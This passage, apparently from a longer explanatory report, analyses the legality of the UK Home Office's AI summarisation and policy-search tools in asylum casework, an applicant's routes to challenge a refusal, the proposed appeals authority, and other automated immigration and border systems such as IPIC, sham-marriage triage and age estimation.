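Before making a decision, a public body must take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case in which the House of Lords held that the education secretary had no adequate basis for overruling a council that wanted to keep its grammar schools. In *Law Society* (2024), the High Court held that the Lord Chancellor had acted irrationally in setting fees for criminal defence solicitors without sufficient inquiries.

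The barristers argue that the duty is heightened for ACS and APS because asylum decisions concern such basic rights. They list five things the Home Office needs to investigate:

| Subject | What the Home Office did before the rollout | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often the tools are inaccurate | Specialists checked every ACS summary in the pilot | Any error rate for APS |
| The effect on decisions | Reviewers compared decisions made with and without each tool | Samples large enough to detect serious harm |
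| Bias | Analysts compared outcomes for some groups | Enough cases to cover other characteristics |
| Alternatives to AI | Nothing that it has published | Any sign that it considered them |
| Monitoring after launch | It ran an inbox and expert testing for APS | A finished plan for ACS on launch day |

The barristers suggest several alternatives. The Home Office could rewrite dense CPINs or give them better subheadings, and caseworkers could use an ordinary word search. The department could also recruit or train more caseworkers, or use AI only to pick out straightforward claims that it is likely to grant, as they say Canada does. Instead of summarising the transcript, a tool could index it, showing, for example, which paragraphs mention torture. An index could also miss a paragraph, but a caseworker who followed it would read the applicant's own words.

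The Court of Appeal explained in *Balajigari* (2019) that it is mainly for the public body to decide how to investigate, and that judges should not intervene just because further inquiries would have been sensible. A court could well decide that the Home Office's pilots were enough inquiry into ACS, despite their weaknesses.

The department is in a weaker position on APS, which it rolled out without any published error rate. Much could depend on whether officials considered the evaluation's advice to fix known limitations before the rollout. If they did and had reasons to go ahead anyway, the department could show a court the record. The case against it would be much stronger if they never considered the advice.

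### Accuracy and access under data protection law

An ACS summary is personal data under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Much of it is likely to fall into specially protected categories, such as political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Organisations must process personal data accurately and transparently, explain why they are using it, give people access to it and correct mistakes. The barristers say the Home Office will breach these duties if its summaries are inaccurate, if it does not tell applicants that it will use ACS, or if it denies them the chance to see and correct the summary.

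One advantage of the accuracy argument over the argument about mistakes of fact is that it does not depend on the decision. If a summary gives a date that the applicant never gave, the Home Office holds inaccurate data about that person even if it grants asylum. The department could reply that the law requires only "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, and that a summary for orientation can be rougher than the official record. It would then have to explain why asking the applicant is not a reasonable step. Omissions are harder to challenge this way, since every sentence in an incomplete summary may be true.

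The argument about explaining the tools to applicants is weaker. The law requires organisations to explain the purposes for which they use data, and the Home Office could say that the purpose is still to decide an asylum claim, whether or not a caseworker uses AI. The department also has a general privacy notice for its immigration work. But the wider duty of transparency may cover uses of data that people would not expect, and few applicants would expect a language model to rewrite their testimony.

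The barristers do not describe any case of the Home Office refusing an applicant's request for a summary. An applicant who does not know that the summary exists is unlikely to ask for it.

The department might also rely on an exemption in the Data Protection Act 2018 that removes many of these rights when using them would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found an earlier version unlawful because it lacked proper safeguards, in a case brought by the Open Rights Group and the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in the UK. The government then changed the exemption. The barristers cannot see how the current version could apply to ACS, and it is difficult to see how immigration control would suffer if an applicant corrected a summary of their own words.

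### Does a caseworker's signature avoid the rules on automated decisions?

Using the tools in this way is probably lawful, provided the caseworker really makes the decision. UK data protection law has special rules for significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A refusal of asylum is clearly significant, so the question is how much the caseworker must do for the decision not to count as "solely" automated.

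The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK GDPR's ban on most solely automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D. These allow more such decisions, but the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply when a decision uses specially protected data, as asylum decisions almost always do.

Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so the rules would apply if an official signed machine-written refusals without reading them. But a caseworker who uses ACS still has to judge whether the applicant is believable, apply the legal test and write the reasons, and ministers have not described either tool as recommending a result. The barristers accept that, as far as they can tell, caseworkers are not letting AI make their decisions.

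The rules on automated decisions probably also wouldn't apply if a caseworker relied on the summary and skimmed the transcript, because the caseworker would still have decided the claim, even if badly and perhaps unlawfully. There is some legal support for a stricter view. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. But that judgment does not bind British courts, and a summary leaves far more for a person to decide than a credit score does.

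An applicant refused entirely by a machine would have a clear statutory right to know about it and contest it, but one whose caseworker relied on a faulty machine summary has no such right and must depend on the common law and general data protection duties. This could change if the Home Office introduces the letter-writing assistant it is working on, because the more of a refusal the software drafts, the harder it will be to show that the caseworker's involvement was meaningful.

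### The equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. The leading case on AI is *Bridges* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from its duty.

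The Home Office faces a similar difficulty. In February 2026 it told the Open Rights Group that it could not provide information about training data because this belongs to the organisations that created it. That may be a good reason not to publish the information, but after *Bridges* it does not excuse leaving the tools untested. The department could test for bias without the training data, for example by comparing summaries of interviews with men and women, or of interviews in different languages.

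The duty concerns how a decision is made, not its outcome, and the law does not require a department to publish its equality assessment. The barristers therefore say only that they "cannot be satisfied" that the Home Office has met the duty. Alsherif and Deen write that the Home Office cannot demonstrate compliance without an assessment. This goes a little further than the barristers do, because the Home Office could show a court an unpublished assessment.

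Such an assessment may not be good enough. The barristers cite a 2025 case, *TG*, as an example of an inadequate equality assessment leading to a breach. An assessment completed before the pilots cannot have used their results, and officials were still updating the assessments a week before ACS went live. The Home Office has to consider equality before it makes a decision, so its position would be weak if it approved the rollout before finishing that work.

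Some parts of the Equality Act do not apply fully to immigration decisions, which makes a direct claim of discrimination harder. The barristers note these exceptions but do not explore how they would affect a case about ACS or APS.

### What legal force does the AI Playbook have?

The Playbook is guidance, so a department does not break the law simply by departing from it. But courts sometimes require public bodies to follow their own policies. In *Mandalia* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office should have followed its own instructions and asked a student for missing bank statements before refusing him a visa extension.

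The barristers thought the same principle was unlikely to make the Playbook as a whole binding, because it covers every kind of government AI and much of it is too general for an official to apply in a particular case. That could change if the government made it more specific. A Home Office policy on AI in asylum decisions would be binding unless the department had good reasons to depart from it. Detailed rules would protect applicants, but the department has an incentive not to write them because applicants could enforce them.

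The barristers think the Playbook matters indirectly, as evidence of what is fair and reasonable. If the government's own guidance recommends openness about AI, the Home Office will find it harder to argue that openness is impractical. But one passage says that people must be aware of AI in services "they're interacting with", and the Home Office could reply that caseworkers, not applicants, interact with ACS.

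International standards have even less legal force. A UNESCO recommendation that the UK adopted in 2021 says people should be fully informed when AI contributes to a decision about them. This closely supports the barristers' view, but the recommendation is not part of domestic law. The UK has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which requires safeguards for people whose human rights AI significantly affects, but had not ratified it when the barristers wrote.

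### What the October findings change

The Open Rights Group writes that its findings "support these assertions", meaning the opinion's conclusions. That is true of some of them:

| Argument | What the October findings add | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The minister confirms that applicants are still not specifically told, and specialists failed 22% of sampled summaries | Stronger |
| Mistake of fact | More faulty summaries, but no decision that rests on one | Slightly stronger in general, unchanged for any one applicant |
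| Overlooked evidence and Article 3 | A low relevance score cannot fail a summary, and the monthly decision check excludes summaries | Stronger |
| Inquiries before the rollout | Little about what officials knew at the time | Mostly unchanged |
| Monitoring since the rollout | Few checks on ACS, and expert testing of APS has stopped | Stronger |
| Accuracy of personal data | Evidence that some live summaries are faulty | Stronger |
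| Access to personal data | No reported refusal of a request for a summary | Unchanged |
| Equality duty | No published comparison of failure rates between groups | Mostly unchanged |
| Automated decisions | No evidence that caseworkers sign without deciding | Unchanged |
| Legal force of the Playbook | Further departures from the guidance | Unchanged |

On fairness, the barristers could write only that applicants "appear" not to be informed, and they relied on what the department said about the pilot and its plans. Turley's letter confirms that applicants are not informed during live use. The failure rate also matters to fairness, because the more often summaries are wrong, the more an applicant would gain from checking one.

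The 203 checks could also help the Home Office, because they show that it monitored ACS after launch, as the barristers said it had to. But it also has to consider what the checks found. In a legal challenge, it would need to explain what it did once it knew that specialists had failed 45 of those summaries, and why it thought it reasonable to keep using the tool without showing applicants the results. It has less evidence of monitoring for APS, because expert testing of that tool has stopped.

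## How could a refused applicant challenge a decision?

Most refused applicants can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where they can win without proving anything about ACS. But the average appeal takes more than a year, and the judge does not rule on whether the Home Office used the tool lawfully. Judicial review can test the Home Office's practice, and the data regulator can order the department to hand over or correct a summary. An applicant has to find out that a summary exists before using either route against ACS.

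Suppose that on 7 December 2026 the Home Office refuses the claim of the shopkeeper from the invented interview. In the refusal letter, the caseworker accepts that two men held the shopkeeper for three nights but sees no sign that they remained interested afterwards. The ACS summary left out the shopkeeper's statement, on page 31 of the transcript, that a cousin had seen the men's car outside the mother's house.

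### Finding out about the summary

A refusal letter is unlikely to mention ACS, because the Home Office does not specifically tell applicants about its use of AI. But every caseworker has had access to ACS since 27 April 2026, so a lawyer whose client was refused after that date has good reason to ask whether it was used.

The lawyer can write to the Home Office, but may get only a general reply. A subject access request, which asks an organisation for a copy of one's own personal data, is more powerful. It is free, and the department must normally answer within a month, or three months if the request is complex. The shopkeeper should ask specifically for the ACS summary, any record of when the caseworker opened it, and the questions the caseworker put to APS, because a request for "my file" might produce only the main case documents. The department could try to rely on the immigration exemption,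 though the barristers doubt that it covers ACS.

The third possibility is disclosure during a legal case. In an appeal, the Home Office must provide the interview record and any unpublished document that it mentions in the refusal letter or relies on. It could argue that an ACS summary falls into neither category. A judge can order it to produce the summary, but may see little point when the transcript is available. In a judicial review, public bodies have a "duty of candour", which requires them to explain how they reached a decision even if this hurts their case. The shopkeeper would therefore have a better chance of getting the summary in a judicial review of how the caseworker decided the claim.

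The deadlines make all this harder:

| Step in the hypothetical case | Date |
|---|---|
| The Home Office refuses the claim | 7 December 2026 |
| The shopkeeper sends a subject access request | 8 December 2026 |
| Usual deadline for an appeal | 21 December 2026 |
| Normal deadline for the Home Office's answer | 8 January 2027 |
| Usual last date for starting a judicial review | Early March 2027 |
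| Deadline for the answer if the request is complex | 8 March 2027 |
| Tribunal decision, at the average speed of early 2026 | March 2028 |

The shopkeeper has to appeal before the Home Office has to answer, and could even run out of time for a judicial review. Judges can extend these time limits, and not having known about the summary might be a good reason to do so, but applicants can't count on it.

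### Does the Home Office keep the summaries?

The Home Office has not said publicly whether it keeps ACS summaries on applicants' files. It must have kept at least some for a while, because specialists marked 203 and reviewed 56 a second time, but that does not show what happens to the rest. The data protection assessments ought to give a retention period, but the department has released only redacted versions.

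The Home Office cannot reliably recreate a summary it has deleted. Running the tool again could produce a summary that includes the car, particularly if developers have since changed the prompt or the model. The shopkeeper's lawyer should therefore ask the department to preserve the summary as soon as the refusal arrives. Destroying data to avoid answering an access request is a criminal offence, but routine deletion before the request is not.

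Even with the summary, the shopkeeper might not be able to prove that it caused the mistake. The car is missing from both the summary and the caseworker's reasons, which suggests that the caseworker relied on the summary, but the caseworker could also have read page 31 and forgotten it. An invented detail would be stronger evidence, because if "March" appeared in the summary and the refusal letter but nowhere in the transcript, there would be few explanations other than reliance on the summary.

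### What each route can achieve

| Route | What it can put right | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office review before an appeal hearing | The department can withdraw the refusal, which is quicker than a hearing | Force the department to change its mind |
| Appeal to the First-tier Tribunal | A judge can find that the shopkeeper is a refugee | Decide whether the use of ACS is lawful |
| Judicial review of the refusal | A judge can cancel the decision and make the department decide again | Grant asylum |
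| Judicial review of the policy | A judge can rule that applicants must be told about ACS or see their summaries | Show that a particular refusal was wrong |
| Complaint to the Information Commission | The regulator can order the department to release or correct the summary | Overturn the refusal |

An appeal suits the shopkeeper best. Since the law changed in 2014, an appellant has had to show that removal would breach the UK's obligations to refugees or the appellant's own human rights. Showing that the Home Office's procedure was unfair is not enough. This makes the tribunal a poor place to challenge ACS, but it also means that the shopkeeper doesn't need to know about the tool, and the lawyer can point the judge directly to page 31.

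Judicial review is normally a last resort, so a judge would probably tell the shopkeeper to appeal instead. Judicial review matters most to people whose claims the Home Office has certified as "clearly unfounded", because they have no appeal. To defend a certificate, the department has to show that no judge could reasonably have allowed an appeal, and one overlooked fact could make that impossible. But winning would usually give the applicant only a new decision or a chance to appeal.

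A challenge to the policy could help far more people, because a ruling that applicants must see their summaries before a decision would apply to every new claim. The Home Office might then tell caseworkers to send out the summaries, or decide that ACS no longer saved enough time to be worth using.

Data protection law can help when a summary leaves something out, because people have a right to have incomplete personal data completed as well as false data corrected. The Home Office could reply that a summary meant for orientation can be rough. Even if the applicant won that argument, the refusal would stand until the Home Office or a judge changed it. The regulator cannot award compensation, though a court can.

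The Open Rights Group's barristers wanted the chief inspector to examine the tools, but the inspector does not take up individual cases. An inspection might lead to better safeguards, though it would come too late to help the shopkeeper.

### Has anyone taken the tools to court?

When the Open Rights Group published the barristers' opinion in March 2026, it said the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges by asylum applicants". General web searches on 6 December 2026 found no legal claim about ACS or APS, and no pre-action letter, the formal warning that normally comes before a judicial review. The searches did not cover court records, and pre-action letters are often private, so a case could be under way without publicity. The group does not mention legal action in the summary of its October report.

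The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the tools are lawful. ACS had been live for little more than seven months by early December, and applicants can't complain about a summary they don't know exists. Most people who do find out will also be able to appeal, which is a better way to get protection. A lawyer acting for one client may have no reason to spend months on a test case.

A campaigning organisation could bring the case if a court accepted that it had a sufficient interest. It would be challenging the policy of not telling applicants, so it would not have to show that a summary had damaged a particular claim. The Home Office would probably object that the three-month limit ran from the rollout in April. A recently refused applicant could answer that objection more easily, so a joint claim might be safest.

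### Does an appeal put the mistake right?

The Home Office's best answer to worries about faulty summaries is that a judge will look at the claim afresh. This is a good answer for the shopkeeper if they have a lawyer and can wait. The judge can read the fact missing from the summary in the transcript, and the Home Office cannot normally remove the shopkeeper from the UK while the appeal is pending.

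But asylum appeals took a mean of 67 weeks in January to March 2026, and an average of 54 weeks a year earlier, according to *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (interim report)* by the Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK. At 67 weeks, the shopkeeper would get a decision in about March 2028. The tribunal has applied a new timetable to appeals lodged since 12 August 2026, according to Dingley, so the shopkeeper's case might move faster than older ones.

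Even if the shopkeeper eventually won, they would have spent more than a year not knowing whether they could stay, possibly apart from family, because of a fact the Home Office already had.

The Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA), a body for immigration lawyers, names poor initial decisions and "the legal aid crisis" as the root causes of delay. If ILPA (2026) is right, many applicants will also struggle to find a lawyer, the person most likely to notice page 31. Without one, an applicant could still mention the car to the judge, but might not realise that the caseworker had missed it.

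An appeal is less effective when a mistake has affected the interview. If a gap in an APS answer meant the caseworker never asked about an earlier detention, the applicant can still tell the judge about the detention, but the Home Office may then ask why they did not mention it before. The mistake could make a truthful applicant look unreliable. Judges can also miss mistakes, as the first judge did in the Moroccan woman's case.

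Some judges may also use AI. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have been trained on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot. It can produce case outlines and summaries, but judges are not meant to use it to analyse evidence. It can also point out matters missing from a decision, which might help a judge avoid the kind of omission that harmed the shopkeeper. There is no evidence that Copilot has affected the result of an appeal.

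None of this applies to people with no right of appeal. They depend on judicial review, which is harder to start without a lawyer and does not normally decide whether they are refugees. An appeal can therefore correct the mistake for many applicants, but that does not justify leaving summaries unchecked. Preventing the mistake would also cost less than correcting it on appeal. According to the Asylum Information Database, the National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of the decisions it sampled from the year to May 2025, so the tribunal already has many other mistakes to correct.

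### How the Immigration and Asylum Bill would change appeals

The government wants to move asylum appeals from the tribunal to a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. Under clause 1 of the UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, as it reached the House of Lords, the authority must "aim to be accessible, fair and independent" and to work quickly. It must also have regard to the public interest, including its role as "a key part of the immigration and asylum system".

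The Home Secretary would appoint the authority's chair, its professional standards officer and its first two senior executives. The chief executive would then appoint the adjudicators. Senior adjudicators would need at least two years of legal practice or suitable experience of legal work, but other adjudicators could come from different backgrounds. Ministers would have a duty to uphold the authority's independence and could not use special access to influence particular decisions.

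The government's main reason is speed. It says a single appeal route would reduce delays and stop repeated appeals from prolonging cases, according to Solicitor News' *UK unveils new appeals body to fast-track removals of failed asylum seekers*. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, has compared the adjudicators to magistrates, most of whom are not lawyers. Migrants would also have to make all their claims at once, according to So (2026) in *Lawyers slam UK government's pitch to establish a non-judge body*.

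Critics object most strongly to the Home Office's influence over the authority that would hear appeals against its refusals. In a statement on 1 July, ILPA called the authority an "executive-controlled body" that would weaken the separation of powers. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Bar Council warns against Government plan to replace judge-led immigration appeals system* reports that the Bar Council sees no convincing justification for letting people without legal qualifications decide appeals. The legal charity JUSTICE says in *Immigration and Asylum Bill* that the change will probably make the backlog worse.

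The backlog prediction is uncertain, because more adjudicators could well hear more appeals once trained. The objection about independence is stronger, because one side in every appeal would choose the authority's leaders, and a ban on influencing individual decisions does not remove that concern.

A careful adjudicator without a law degree could find the car on page 31 and understand its importance, so legal training might matter less in the shopkeeper's case than it seems. They would find it harder to assess an argument about whether the Home Office must disclose an ACS summary. A faster appeal would help the shopkeeper if the hearing was still thorough, but it would leave less time to obtain the summary.

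An applicant could challenge most of the authority's decisions only by asking it to review them or by appealing to the Upper Tribunal. According to UK Parliament's *Committee Stage* (2026), MP Siân Berry proposed allowing judicial review of the authority's decisions, while fellow MPs Chris Philp and Matt Vickers proposed removing the appeal to the Upper Tribunal. Neither change is in the Lords version. The restriction does not cover Home Office decisions, so an applicant could still seek judicial review of a "clearly unfounded" certificate or of the policy on ACS.

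The Bill could also give applicants less time to act after they lose an appeal. Under a government amendment in UK Parliament's *Report Stage* (2026), officials could give notice of removal at least five working days before a person's appeal rights run out. Someone who learned about a faulty summary only after that might have little time to find a lawyer. A clause in the same paper would let the parliamentary ombudsman investigate the authority's administration, but not its adjudicators' decisions.

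The Commons passed the Bill by 290 votes to 94 on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commons Passes Bill Extending Standard Migrant Settlement Wait to 10 Years* (2026). The House of Lords' *Order Paper for 6 January 2027* lists the Bill's second reading, the first main debate there. Peers can still amend the Bill. If the authority opens at the end of 2027, as Dingley expects, the shopkeeper's appeal could still be waiting for a hearing. Clause 20 would let the government specify cases for the First-tier Tribunal to hear instead of the authority, so some appeals may stay with a judge.

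## What else did the group find about AI in immigration and at the border?

On 27 October 2026 the Open Rights Group reported that the Home Office is using or trying out automated tools to flag possible sham marriages, prioritise enforcement cases, estimate ages, search phones and watch the coast. Official documents confirm the main facts about several of these tools, but there is little evidence of how often most of them go wrong. Some of the tools may not use AI.

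### The report and the "hostile environment"

In *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi (2026) argues that AI is becoming part of crucial stages of the immigration system and could eventually shape all of it. Chiusi blames successive governments for treating migration as a technical problem, and worries about bias, secrecy and dependence on foreign suppliers. The 105-page report draws on earlier research, interviews with experts and Home Office documents released under freedom of information law.

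The report's full title refers to a "Digital Hostile Environment". Theresa May introduced the original hostile environment as Home Secretary in 2012, according to *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns* (Elton, 2026). The measures against people without legal status included vans carrying the message "go home", and later laws made landlords and banks check people's immigration status, as employers already had to. In the Windrush scandal, many long-settled people from the Caribbean lost their jobs or homes through such checks because they could not prove their legal status.

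The comparison fits some of the systems better than others. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported that the Home Office introduced automated detection of sham marriages in 2015 as part of the hostile environment. A satellite used to find boats has much less to do with checks on people's daily lives.

The table covers the systems on Chiusi's list and a tool for reviewing GPS tags, which the charity Privacy International describes in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*.

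| System | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Basis for this description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage triage tool | Details of couples referred to the Home Office | Pass or fail | Officials who investigate marriages | Official documents |
| IPIC | Immigration, detention, health and criminal records | A ranked list of cases with a suggested next step | Immigration Enforcement staff | Official documents, partly redacted |
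| GPS tag review tool | Tagging and bail records | A "harm score" and a recommendation on the ankle tag | Officials who review tags every quarter | Privacy International's reading of disclosed documents |
| Age estimation | Probably a photograph of the face | An estimated age | Border officials, from 2027 | Home Office plans and tests, and inference |
| Live facial recognition | Camera footage and a watchlist | Alerts about possible matches | Officers on the spot | Home Office policy, the group's report and the usual design |
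| Phone searches | The contents of a phone | Possible evidence of immigration offences | Probably investigators | The group's report and inference |
| Drones, satellites and towers | Images of the sea and coast | Probably sightings of boats | Probably border and rescue services | The group's report and inference |
| Cerberus | Unclear | Assessments of possible threats | Probably border officials | The group's report and inference |

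### Marriages that the Home Office suspects are shams

A sham marriage is one that a couple enters only to get around immigration law. The current sham marriage triage tool dates from April 2019, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Its developers used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. The data came from three years of marriage referrals, but the Home Office did not specify which years.

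This method can repeat past prejudices in new decisions. If officials used to look harder at couples of one nationality, they would have found more sham marriages in that group, even if such marriages were equally common in others. The tool could then learn to fail couples of that nationality more often.

Public Law Project (2021) obtained Home Office documents suggesting that couples of some nationalities are more likely to face investigation. The true rate of sham marriages may also differ by nationality, so this doesn't prove error. It would help to know what share of the failed couples were genuine. If half of one nationality's failed couples were genuine, but only a fifth of another's, the tool would probably be too quick to fail the first group.

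The Home Office's equality assessment raised the possibility of indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. According to Public Law Project, the Information Rights Tribunal, which hears freedom of information disputes, agreed that "there will be some indirect discrimination" and "potential bias". However, the tribunal was deciding what the department had to disclose, not whether the tool was lawful. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if it is sufficiently justified.

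The Public Law Project then started a legal challenge to the tool itself. The Home Office declined to comment on the specifics, according to the BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. Chiusi still lists the tool among the systems in use or on trial.

Foxglove's earlier challenge to the Home Office's algorithm for visa applications led the department to agree in August 2020 to stop using it "pending a redesign", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Foxglove's client, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, had argued that the algorithm was discriminatory and irrational. The department withdrew it before a hearing, so no court ruled on either argument.

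### IPIC and the choice of whom to pursue

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, helps Immigration Enforcement staff choose which case to work on next. Officials set "business rules" that include or exclude people who meet certain conditions. The software applies the rules to the department's records and lists the matching cases in order of priority, with a suggested action for each. A member of staff accepts or rejects each suggestion, and an accepted action starts only after staff enter it in the main casework system. This is the Home Office's account, which the regulator, the ICO, accepted in its *Decision notice* (2024).

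The government says IPIC has been running since 2019–2020, and it is used in removal cases involving about 41,000 people, according to Eastern Eye (2024). Its suggestions can be about children as well as adults.

IPIC may not count as AI. The Home Office told the regulator that the tool "is not trained", which suggests that it follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. This weakens one of the group's general arguments, that AI reproduces bias because it learns from biased data. Fixed rules can also discriminate, but the bias would come from the rules people wrote, the records they used or the filters staff chose. Privacy International found that staff can filter cases by nationality, which is a more specific reason for concern.

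The Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* says IPIC helps to prioritise asylum claims, which goes further than the Home Office's description. The Home Office says it does not use IPIC for applications for permission to enter or stay, and that the tool never recommends granting or refusing one. A refused asylum seeker could still appear on an IPIC list when officials decide whose removal to pursue.

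A similar disagreement concerns immigration bail, which lets people live outside detention under certain conditions. Privacy International says training materials mention IPIC recommendations about bail conditions, while the Home Office says it does not use the tool to decide them. Both could be right if IPIC suggests reviewing someone's conditions without suggesting what to change. The Information Commissioner read the withheld material in full and saw no evidence of the wider use that the requester suspected.

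IPIC's design may make staff too ready to agree with it. They must give a reason for rejecting a suggestion but not for accepting one, so agreeing takes slightly less work. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The department says it sets no targets for either choice, but without figures on how often staff accept bad suggestions, it is impossible to know how much the design affects their decisions.

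The records are another source of error. According to Privacy International, the Home Office has listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If a record wrongly shows that someone's permission to stay has expired, IPIC could apply its rules correctly and still recommend action against a person who is in the UK legally. The department says it checks a random sample of data from each feature or rule every year, but the decision notice does not include the results.

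### GPS tags and the harm score

Some people on immigration bail have to wear a GPS ankle tag. The Home Office reviews each case every quarter, with help from the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. The tool can recommend keeping the tag or moving the person to a tracking device they carry. It can also generate a "harm score", which sets the minimum time the person must wear the tag.

Privacy International argues that the score may amount to a decision with no meaningful human involvement. If officials apply it automatically, it is a stronger case of automated decision-making than ACS, because it determines how long a person wears the tag. The charity also found signs of an unpublished policy under which the tool treats any loss of contact with a tag as a breach of bail. A flat battery or a fault could then count against someone who had followed the rules.

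In August 2025 the charity complained to the data protection regulator about both tools. Its summary of the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gives no outcome. The charity often qualifies its claims with "appears" and "seemingly" because the Home Office had redacted many of the documents. But the charity published redacted manuals and a data protection assessment with the complaint, so readers can check much of its reasoning.

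### Estimating the age of young asylum seekers

The Home Office plans to start using AI in 2027 to estimate the ages of young asylum seekers. In the department's tests, the technology performed worse for some groups, notably Africans, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026). Human Rights Watch wants the department to scrap the plan. This is the most direct evidence of bias in these systems because the department measured the difference itself.

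Even a modest error matters near the age of 18. Suppose the tool's estimates for 17-year-olds average 17 and typically vary by two and a half years. It would then estimate that about a third of them were 18 or over. If it also overestimated one group's ages by a year on average, that share would rise to half for that group. A child whom officials treat as an adult can end up living with adult strangers.

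Officials who judge age from appearance also make mistakes, so the tool could still be an improvement. To find out, the department would need to compare the tool's errors with the officials' errors, separately for each group.

The Open Rights Group overstates how far the age estimation plan has got. Its press release, *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’*, lists age estimation among the things that AI is "currently" being used for. Chiusi more carefully describes the whole list as systems that the government is trialling or using.

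### Facial recognition at ports

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people. The Home Office has tried it at the Port of Holyhead in Wales to find people with deportation orders, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

False alerts can outnumber correct ones even when the software is quite accurate. For example, if 10,000 passengers pass a camera and two are on the list, software that finds both but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others would give officers about 12 alerts, about ten of them wrong. The real figures for Holyhead could be much better or worse. An officer can correct a false match by checking documents, but only after the passenger has been stopped.

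That check does not help if the software finds the right person but the department's record is wrong. Kaelynn Narita of the3million warns that incorrect records could lead to people being wrongly flagged, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Narita wants the department to be open about the data before using it to target anyone.

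The Home Office has published a policy on facial recognition in immigration enforcement describing its safeguards, so "near total secrecy" is too strong a description of this system, even if important results remain unpublished.

### Phones, the Channel and Cerberus

The public evidence on the remaining systems shows little more than that they exist. Chiusi writes that the government is using or testing AI to sift through the phones of people who entered the UK irregularly. Useful error rates would show how often the software flags innocent messages and how often it misses relevant ones, such as a threat that supports the owner's asylum claim. In *HM* (2022), the High Court found that the Home Office had unlawfully seized phones from people arriving in small boats under a secret blanket policy. That case was not about AI, but it is a good reason to publish rules for phone searches.

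At sea, the government uses drones, satellites and surveillance towers made by Anduril, an American defence company. Chiusi asks how the public can judge whether the towers save lives or lead to more deaths when the results are secret. Earlier sightings could help rescuers reach a sinking boat, but surveillance could also lead smugglers to take more dangerous routes. No public evidence shows which effect is larger.

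Cerberus is a Home Office project meant to identify unknown threats at the border. Chiusi fears that it could automate racial profiling, but notes that outsiders do not know whether it uses fixed rules or machine learning. The fear is therefore an inference from what such systems can do rather than a finding about Cerberus. The Home Office has published an accounting officer assessment of the project, in which a senior official explains why the spending is justified.

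### How much secrecy comes from national security?

Chiusi writes that officials "routinely" cite national security to refuse information requests or redact documents. But in the two best publicly documented cases, the Home Office gave other reasons. It withheld details of IPIC because disclosure could harm immigration controls, and details of the marriage tool mainly under law enforcement exemptions.

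The department argues that people who knew IPIC's rules could make their cases look unimportant and avoid removal. Privacy International replies that knowing what kinds of action the tool recommends does not reveal how it chooses them. The Commissioner sided with the department in 2024. The department's argument is reasonable for withholding the exact rules, but much weaker for withholding general error rates, which would not help anyone avoid enforcement.

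The Home Office also sometimes releases more information after first refusing. It received the IPIC request in October 2023 and released more material a year later, after the requester had complained to the regulator.

Chiusi also alleges that the authorities pressured at least one researcher to withdraw published findings. This would be more serious than an ordinary refusal, but the report's summary does not identify the researcher or the authority, so its readers cannot judge the allegation.

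### The recommendations and the Home Office's position

Chiusi makes five recommendations:

- Stop treating AI as a solution to immigration, and put people first.
- Fill gaps in regulation, ban uses such as mass live surveillance of public spaces, and regulate high-risk systems before anyone deploys them.
- Strengthen freedom of information law, define national security more narrowly and create a robust public register of government AI.
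- Reduce the influence of large technology companies and dependence on foreign suppliers.
- Treat criticism of AI as part of a wider challenge to anti-immigration politics.

The second and third proposals are the easiest to turn into law. A narrower definition of national security would not have forced disclosure about IPIC, because the department relied on a different exemption. A good register entry would probably help more, since people could learn from it that the tool exists and what data it uses. The group is wrong to say that "there is no regulation", because data protection and equality law already apply, and Chiusi's call to fill gaps is more accurate.

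Two MPs wrote forewords. Bell Ribeiro-Addy, who had tabled questions for the October investigation, criticises the Home Office for not explaining who is accountable when its systems fail. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party says applicants need to know about any use of AI in their case so they can challenge mistakes, and that "a quicker wrong decision is not an improvement". In the passages the group quotes, both MPs support more openness and accountability, but neither mentions a ban.

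The Home Office usually says that AI does not replace human decision-makers. A spokesperson repeated this to WIRED in October about ACS and APS, Bot Mutiny reported, and the department has said much the same about IPIC. This is less reassuring for tools that select people for scrutiny. An official may eventually decide that a marriage is genuine, but only after the couple has been investigated because software gave them a failing result.

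### How does the evidence compare with the October report's?

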